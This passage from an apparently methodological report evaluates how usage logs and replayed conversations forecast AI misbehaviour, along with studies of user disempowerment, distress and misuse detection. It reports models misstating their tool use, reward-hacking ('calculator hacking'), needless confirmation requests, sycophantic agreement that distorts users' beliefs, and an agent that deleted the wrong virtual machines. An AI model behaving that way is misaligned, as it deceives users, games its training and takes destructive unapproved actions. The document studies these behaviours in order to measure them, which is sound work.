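5. After release, the same graders label real traffic from the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

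The notation $X \to Y$ means that model $X$ answers openings from model $Y$'s traffic. For a misbehaviour $c$, $r_c(X \to Y)$ is its rate in the replay and $r_c(X)$ is its rate once people use $X$. Written as sums over situations, like the overall rate at the start of this report, these are

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \sum_s p_s^{Y} d_s^{X} \quad\text{and}\quad r_c(X) = \sum_s p_s^{X} d_s^{X},$$

where $p_s^{Y}$ is the share of situation $s$ in $Y$'s traffic and $d_s^{X}$ is how often $X$ misbehaves in that situation. The forecast is therefore right if the mix of requests stays the same and the new model behaves in the replay as it would in real use.

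Suppose the old model claims to have read a web page it never opened in 40 of every 100,000 turns, so $r(Y) = 40$. The new model responds to 100,000 openings from old conversations and makes this kind of false claim 60 times, so $r(X \to Y) = 60$ and OpenAI expects a rise. After release, the actual rate is 90. The forecast correctly predicted a rise but was too low by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so a forecast of 135 would have had the same error.

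### The test on four GPT-5 releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that took place from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 tracked behaviours involve content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded only the last reply in each conversation.

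Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One predicts that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a deliberately difficult test made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine of the 20 behaviours, and OpenAI warns that its error rates don't represent average traffic.

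Replay's best result was in predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, behaviours covered by both methods changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the hard prompts.

Three of the hard prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as wrong. This is a weakness of hard prompts, because a test that every model passes can't be used to predict a change. Without those three cases, the replay was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times out of 10. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

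Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. This is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

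### Compared with last time's rate

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, the researchers publicly registered the hypothesis that the replay would beat the forecast "same rate as last time". They scored each forecast $p$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr],$$

where $K$ is the number of flagged turns among the $N$ they checked. A forecast that made the real count seem less surprising gets a lower, better score.

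The replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the replay would occur by chance about two thirds of the time. The table lists some of the hits and misses.

| Flagged turns per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
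| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few behaviours determine the average score. Common behaviours get more weight, so the forecast for fabricated facts, which was too low by a factor of 2.5, worsened the replay's score more than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of 21. The registered file also contained a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error changed the replay's score from slightly better than the baseline's to slightly worse.

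Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better on larger changes, which matter more. It had a smaller error than repeating the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Selecting those behaviours favours the replay, because repeating the old rate is wrong by at least that factor for every one of them. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much.

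Still, a forecast of no change can't warn of a new problem, and the replay gave a very good warning about lying about tools, which tripled. By the published rates, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. Five of these moved in the forecast direction. The other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) became more common, although the forecast was that they would become less common.

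Comparing replays of the two models avoids part of this problem, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out. The directional results above use such comparisons.

OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. These did not clearly beat either of the simpler methods (p = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against the hard prompts). The team then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the real rates. The published results therefore test blind forecasts, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to release the model. The final analysis favours the replay over the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected a mistake in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation.

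### Calculator hacking

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, which OpenAI had first noticed in GPT-5.1. For example, if a user asks what share £400 is of a £1,200 deposit, the model might use its browser tool as a calculator and then reply as though it had searched the web. The answer may well be correct, but the user is misled about where it came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. It could plausibly result from training that rewarded using the search tool whether or not the search helped.

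Calculator hacking is also the study's main evidence that a replay can reveal new problems. When the researchers used GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's conversations, their automated audit found the behaviour, although the old conversations didn't contain it. An audit before the release would have caught it. But this was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the four releases, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. They call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

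For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times in the sample, which the study assumed but did not test separately.

The replay badly underestimated a known behaviour, calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, more than 80% below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

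### Replay errors and changes in traffic

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things or because the model behaves differently in the replay. To separate these causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. That replay has the right requests and the right model, so apart from sampling noise, any remaining gap from the real rate comes from the environment. The full error is the product of the two parts:

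$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The two rates in the first fraction on the right differ only in the openings, and those in the second differ only in the environment. Suppose the forecast is 20, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 40, and the real rate is 30. The change in requests then halved the forecast and the environment raised it by a third, which left it a third too low. A forecast can therefore look good because two errors offset each other, as these partly did.

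The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But privacy measures can also distort a replay, and the company has to keep those. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that removing identifying details from conversations may lead the grader to wrongly flag facts as fabricated. This could happen if a model fills a gap where a name used to be.

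The error due to traffic may be small only because the GPT-5 releases were close together and fairly similar. The researchers took conversation openings from a long period of the old model's use, and later analysis suggested that using only the most recent weeks might have reduced this error further.

### Replaying an agent's tools

A replay is harder when the model acts on things outside the conversation. If the tenant's assistant searched the web in March, the same search in June may return different pages. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each of which reads or changes files, servers or databases. Testers often can't restore all of these to their original state. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the damage the test is meant to predict, such as leaked data or deleted files.

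OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes what the command would have returned. To make its answers realistic, OpenAI gave it four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical command can get an identical result, including a temporary failure that might have provoked misbehaviour;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need the network;
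- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

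This shows that GPT-5.4, used in this way, couldn't tell the endings apart. A better judge might, and the simulator was also GPT-5.4, so the judge and simulator may miss the same flaws. A plausible result can also be wrong in a way that matters. For example, if the simulator gives the agent access that a real server would have refused, the session looks normal, but the agent never meets the obstacle that might have led it to get around the rules. Some of the realism also comes from the original session, which helps less when the new model approaches the task differently.

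Comparing the replay's rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a more direct check. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

OpenAI has since used simulated tools to assess new models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated session as the real one 42% of the time. That is lower than the earlier 49.5%, but a newer judge may be better at spotting fakes. The replay indicated that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of Sol, it found increases of similar size. This agreement is good evidence for the method because it concerns severe actions and compares the replay with what happened. In one real case, a user had approved the deletion of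 three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others instead.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's logs, so OpenAI tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues replaced the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations with one from the new model, then compared the rates of behaviours with those in real ChatGPT use. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, versus 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

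Sheahan and Carroll (2026) add two older models in a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They find a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates, with 95% of the forecasts within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A WildChat forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 is therefore compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts this rough can distinguish a very rare behaviour from a common one, but they can't detect that a behaviour has doubled.

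Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, even though the original conversations were with much older models. The predictions were far less accurate for behaviours that depend on tools or longer tasks. For the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

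An outside auditor would have further disadvantages. OpenAI ran these tests with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses, but someone who reaches a model through an API may get different ones. The auditor also can't see the model's hidden reasoning, though leaving it out made only a modest difference on average. Most importantly, only the company can check the forecasts against real traffic. The tests suggest that WildChat is a rough guide to OpenAI's chat models, but other companies would have to publish similar comparisons before anyone could say this about their models.

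Sheahan and Carroll also tried WildChat on other companies' models, though they had no real rates to compare with the results. They sent 10,000 conversation openings to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll leave open whether this is because everyday conversations reveal something about behaviour in high-stakes situations or because both methods mostly measure ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using the older model o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the concern remains.

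### Earlier work and later checks

The method grew out of work on "production evaluations" that OpenAI described in a December 2025 post. Three of the researchers on the 2026 paper wrote that post, and the paper uses slightly refined versions of its misalignment categories. OpenAI then included experimental estimates from replayed conversations in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, before publishing the full validation.

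The value of a forecast depends on someone checking it later, and OpenAI hasn't always managed this. By July 2026 it had changed its software too much to fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It says it will prioritise such checks in future system cards. The July card also reports no calculator hacking in the replay of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good news if the repaired software reproduces that behaviour properly, but the earlier version missed about 95% of GPT-5.4's cases, so a count of real conversations would be much more convincing.

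Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet. Outsiders could repeat the WildChat replays, but they lack the real rates. Another AI company could test the whole method on its own logs, and Williams and colleagues have called on other companies to measure how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour.

### What one replayed reply leaves out

A replay stops after the new model's first reply, so it misses failures that become visible only through the user's reaction. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models looked for real conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then tried to work out whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro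 to delete selected data. The assistant's code deleted entire rows, and the problem became apparent only when the user ran it and complained. A replay would end before that complaint, so the same code could easily pass as a good answer.

The replayed conversation also includes the old model's replies. When the tenant asks for an email, the new model has to continue from the old model's claim that the landlord can't keep the money. If the new model would have given her different advice, she might have asked for something else. Such differences could build up over a long conversation, particularly for behaviours like encouraging emotional reliance. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but that result may not hold for behaviours that develop over weeks.

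Old requests are a poorer guide to a new model's behaviour when it can do much more than the old one. People who know that an assistant can't make phone calls don't ask it to ring their landlord. If the next model can make calls, some of them will ask, and the old logs can't be used to predict how it will behave on the call. In the formula above, this situation's share of the old traffic is zero, so sampling more old conversations doesn't help. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

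A larger set of conversations helps with measuring rare behaviours, but only up to a point. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages. It continues to use red-teaming and targeted tests for rarer, more severe failures.

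## What logs show about harm to users and deliberate misuse

A replay can estimate how often a model will give dangerous advice, but not whether anyone will follow it. Logs of real use have nearly the same limit, because they end when the conversation does. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her chats recorded the danger, but only the people around her knew that she later died. In usage data, an account whose owner has died looks the same as one whose owner has switched to another assistant.

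Researchers can use logs to study harm by looking for users who mention it, or by combining the logs with other evidence, such as questionnaires.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs and choices

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowerment mentioned earlier, takes the first approach and separates potential harm from actual harm. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million consumer Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers looked for three kinds of conversation that could have these effects:

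- *Reality distortion potential*: the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is plotting against her.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, for instance by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

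Handing a task to an assistant isn't harmful in itself. A tenant who asks for an email to her landlord may get exactly the email she wants. If she asked for a letter to an estranged sister, it might express feelings she doesn't have, and the transcript may not show whether it does. For this reason, the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of the other two occurred at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Opus also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the assistant.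 About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases, so it would also score above 95% on any set with fewer than 5% severe cases. An error of one level can also move a conversation into or out of the severe count. The screening step lost about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. At rates this low, even a few false flags per 10,000 conversations could account for much of the total. The researchers caution against treating their results as precise estimates.

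The researchers identified actual harm from what users wrote. Some users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, and wrote comments like "it wasn't me". Others described acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers consider these figures likely lower bounds, because people who come to regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but any wrongly flagged conversations would raise the figures, and some of the people counted may have believed the conspiracy theory before using Claude.

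The transcripts also don't establish whether the user or the assistant led the other. Reality distortion most often happened through flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and less often through outright invention. Users usually sought this agreement and built on it, and in most cases the distortion grew during the conversation. A more sceptical assistant might have changed the outcome, or the user might have looked for agreement elsewhere.

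The overall rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An assistant that behaved identically but was used less for coding would therefore have a higher overall rate. This weakens the study's estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The estimate applies Claude's rate to a different service, although the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between providers.

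### The rise in the feedback data

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so the researchers couldn't use them to study a whole year. Instead, they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. In a sample of more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10% throughout.

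Part of the increase came from the six riskiest topics becoming more common, but rates also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which could have caused the rise directly or changed who used Claude and what they told it. However, the researchers note that the increase took several months, so the release alone is unlikely to explain it. Signs of vulnerability also increased substantially, perhaps because users had become more comfortable confiding in Claude.

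The rise could even come from the model improving in other ways. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 500 involve a failed task, 50 have disempowerment potential and 450 have neither. If a better model cuts the failures to 200 and users don't rate the 300 conversations that now succeed, only 700 ratings remain. The 50 conversations with disempowerment potential then make up 7.1% of the sample instead of 5%.

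Replaying the same conversation openings with models from before and after the rise would isolate the model's effect. To find out whether disempowerment potential is becoming more common in ordinary use, Anthropic would have to rate a random sample of all conversations every month, before it deletes them.

### What users' approval shows

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and consistent across topics, so differences in how users rate topics, such as personal problems and programming, don't explain it.

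The result shows that most people who rated these conversations didn't object to them at the time. It is poor evidence that the conversations helped them, since many rated them before they could know how the advice would turn out. It also doesn't show that they preferred a distorting reply to a balanced one, because the data contain no ratings of alternative replies. People who confide in Claude at length may like it more than other users do, and they might have approved of a more cautious reply too.

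Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval ratings were well below average where users' value judgments or actions had been distorted. This is partly true by definition, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret. But approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the assistant that confirmed it, so ratings are least useful when users can't tell that anything is wrong. The feedback data also contained cases of actual value judgment distortion, so finding none in the December sample was weak evidence that they don't occur.

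Approval also matters because companies use human preferences in training. Anthropic's researchers tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from as many as 32 candidates changed the share of disempowering replies little in either direction. The scores therefore didn't strongly favour such replies, which users appeared to like, but they did little to filter them out.

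### Weekly estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress on ChatGPT.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

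For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

With 800 million weekly users, these percentages correspond to 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for suicidal planning, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. A classifier flagged these people's messages, without a clinical examination. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly, and says it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases.

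The counts are also weekly, so they aren't comparable with annual survey figures. The annual total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The actual total must be somewhere between, and OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing how many users it flags more than once.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week but gives no new rates of distress. At the old rate, user growth would raise the number of people with signs of suicidal planning to 1.35 million, even if ChatGPT had become no riskier for anyone.

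OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, measures use instead of distress. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes. This doesn't show how often the reminder was the reason, because many conversations would have ended in those five minutes anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by briefly withholding the reminder from a random group.

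Some questions about safeguards are easier to answer with test accounts than with logs. OpenAI can count the alerts it sends to parents, but not the ones it should have sent and didn't. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, used more than a dozen teen accounts to hold conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Its testers knew what each account had discussed, so they could tell when an alert was missing, and they found that alerts often came late or never. OpenAI disputes the result, saying the testers may have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

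Logs can also make tests more realistic. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, received anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek mental health support from ChatGPT and Claude. It used this information to improve its simulated users, then ran more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Because the users were simulated, the study could assess the quality of the replies but not their effect on people.

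### Why the rates need a baseline

OpenAI's percentages don't show that ChatGPT causes distress, because many people would be in distress without it. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a government study in which 18.1% of adolescents aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023. Forty per cent of those adolescents received no treatment. Any service with many teenage users will therefore have many depressed users, some of whom have few other sources of help.

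To judge whether 0.15% is high, an analyst needs to know how common suicidal planning is among similar people in a similar period. Let $b$ be the share of the general population in this kind of crisis in a given week, and $k$ the number of times more common it is among ChatGPT's users. If a share $t$ of the users in crisis reveal it in their messages, and the classifier makes no mistakes, then

$$\text{share of users flagged} = b \cdot k \cdot t.$$

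Two sets of invented values both give a result of 0.15%. In the first, $b$ is 0.5%, $k$ is 1 and $t$ is 30%, so ChatGPT's users are no more likely to be in crisis than anyone else. In the second, $b$ is 0.1%, $k$ is 3 and $t$ is 50%, so they are three times as likely to be in crisis.

Even the second case wouldn't show that ChatGPT was responsible. People in crisis may be more likely to use it because it is free and available at night, and that would raise $k$ just as a harmful effect would. A helpful effect would lower $k$, but the drop could be hidden if enough people in crisis started using it at the same time. A baseline can therefore show whether the rate is unusual, but explaining the rate requires evidence about what happens to the same people with and without the assistant.

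Even a detailed transcript of an individual case can't show by itself how much a chatbot contributed to harm. PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* describes the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a California teenager who began using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. When he wrote that it was his only friend, apart perhaps from his brother, it replied that it had seen his darkest thoughts and was "Still your friend." His parents blame OpenAI for his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT. Both earlier risk factors and the chatbot's replies could have contributed. To assess the effect of those replies, a court also has to consider what he would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently.

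Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. The article cautions that these links don't establish cause. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide in any year, even if ChatGPT has no effect. The count also includes only cases that became public, so the number of deaths that followed such conversations could be far higher.

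### Logs, surveys and a trial of emotional use

A controlled experiment can provide some of the missing evidence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines logs and surveys with a randomised trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full.

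| | Logs | Survey | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Over 3 million conversations | 4,076 responses | 981 people over 28 days |
| Can establish | How often emotional cues appear, and how unevenly | How those who answered see ChatGPT | How the assigned mode and topic affect people |
| Main gap | What caused any change in a user | The views of those who didn't answer | The effect of using a chatbot at all |

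Phang and colleagues used language models to search the logs for 25 kinds of emotional cue, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. They compared a random group of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, with its heaviest users. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most people showed most cues rarely or never, but some in the top tenth showed a given cue in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group. Over time, some heavy users showed more cues and others fewer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives had caused the changes.

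The survey offered a partial check on the classifiers. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend tended to show more emotional cues in their conversations. But only about 400 people were in both datasets, and all of them had chosen to answer. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode had started as a phone feature.

The trial randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. It also randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or no topics. Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

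In a preliminary set of about 400,000 ordinary logged conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text, but in the trial, Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text conversations. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

Such choices can easily produce a gap of that size. Suppose that some users have emotional conversations half the time, whether they use voice or text, and that other users never do. If the first group makes up 30% of voice users and 5% of text users, 15% of voice conversations will be emotional, compared with 2.5% of text conversations. That is a sixfold difference, even though voice has no effect on anyone. An analyst who had only the logs might have advised OpenAI to restrict the voice feature.

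Participants with personal topics showed more emotional cues than the others, so a count of cues would mark them as the group most at risk. Yet at the same amount of use, they reported less emotional dependence and less problematic use than participants who chose their own topics. They also reported slightly more loneliness, so the result is mixed, but it shows that a classifier for emotional language can't replace a measure of harm.

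At equal amounts of use, the trial's participants with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But voice also led people to use the assistant more. They spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral one, compared with 4.4 with text. Comparing them at equal use leaves out any harm that voice does by keeping people talking longer. Suppose voice lowers a loneliness score by 0.03 at any given amount of use but adds two minutes a day, and each added minute raises the score by 0.02. Voice would then raise the score by 0.01 overall, even though the comparison at equal use would show a benefit. Comparing the groups without adjusting for time would avoid this problem.

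Dropouts may also have weakened the randomisation. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, but only 981 completed the study. If the neutral voice annoyed lonely people and they left, the people who stayed in that group would be less lonely on average, even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

In the logs, the heaviest users showed more emotional cues, and in the trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable by the end. This agreement deserves to be taken seriously, but neither study assigned people to heavy use, so other explanations are possible. Participants who had less contact with others at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more, and someone who had a bad month may have turned to it for company. Randomly assigning different time limits to volunteers who already use ChatGPT heavily would better test whether heavy use causes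 harm.

On average, participants in all the groups became slightly less lonely and socialised less. Since every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't rule out causes other than the chatbot, such as holidays or the season.

The trial was also too small, and its participants used ChatGPT too little, to detect rare harms. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest for about 28 minutes. If a serious problem affected 0.15% of people, which is OpenAI's weekly rate for signs of suicidal planning, a group of 981 would contain one or two cases. Researchers can use logs to find the rare groups that deserve attention, but to measure how a chatbot affects them, they would have to recruit from those groups and follow people for much longer than 28 days.

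### Misuse that shows only across accounts

The disempowerment study's screening step also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so its rates exclude people who use Claude to harm others. Providers look for such people mainly to stop them, and may not be able to recognise them from a single conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude.ai to write spam for search engines. One such request can look like ordinary marketing, since a furniture shop owner might also ask for an article about garden chairs that includes certain search terms. If hundreds of accounts ask for articles with the same structure, one operator is more likely to control them. Clio groups conversations by content, whichever account they come from, so it puts these requests together. An analyst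 who sees a large group with a name like "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation) can pass it to the safety team.

Similar text from many accounts can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that the accounts are coordinated. If a popular marketing course gives its students a template, thousands of unconnected people may send nearly the same request in the same week. Investigators need other information to distinguish these students from a coordinated network, such as whether the accounts send requests at regular intervals day and night.

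Anthropic also uses Clio to look for uses that nobody expected, particularly when it launches new features and before major world events.

As with harm to users, the log shows the attempt but not its outcome. Anthropic could see that the accounts had produced spam, but not how much of it reached a website or whether anyone read it.

### Why detected cases are not prevalence

Providers' threat reports describe misuse that they have detected and often stopped by banning the accounts. These cases are evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but their number is a poor measure of how common it is, because it also depends on how much the provider detects. Suppose a provider reports 20 misuse networks in one year and 40 in the next. If it detected 10% of networks in the first year and 25% in the second, the actual number fell from 200 to 160 while the reported number doubled. Readers could easily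 mistake better detection for a growing threat.

Counts of misuse also depend on the unit. A network of 500 accounts may count as one case or as 500 banned accounts. If investigators later discover that the same operator runs two networks, the number of cases falls by one, even though the misuse itself hasn't changed.

A provider can sometimes estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two detection methods. If one method finds 40 networks, another finds 30, and 10 appear in both, the second method has found a quarter of the first method's cases. If it also finds a quarter of all networks, there are about 120 in total, and the two methods together have found 60. This estimate assumes that the methods work independently. Both probably find careless operators more easily than careful ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

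A provider may find a suspicious conversation and still be unable to tell whether it is misuse. A fraud investigator, a fraudster and a novelist may all ask the same question about how a scam works. Agents' actions can be ambiguous too, because some security tests resemble attacks. Counting every suspicious conversation exaggerates misuse, but a provider that requires clear proof of intent will miss people who misuse the assistant without explaining themselves.

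Misuse may also involve several companies' services. A fraud operation might translate messages with one assistant and make pictures with another, so neither provider's log would show the whole operation. Both providers might miss it, or both might report it, and adding up their reports would then count it twice. Providers could reduce both errors by comparing their findings, but they would have to avoid sharing innocent users' conversations.

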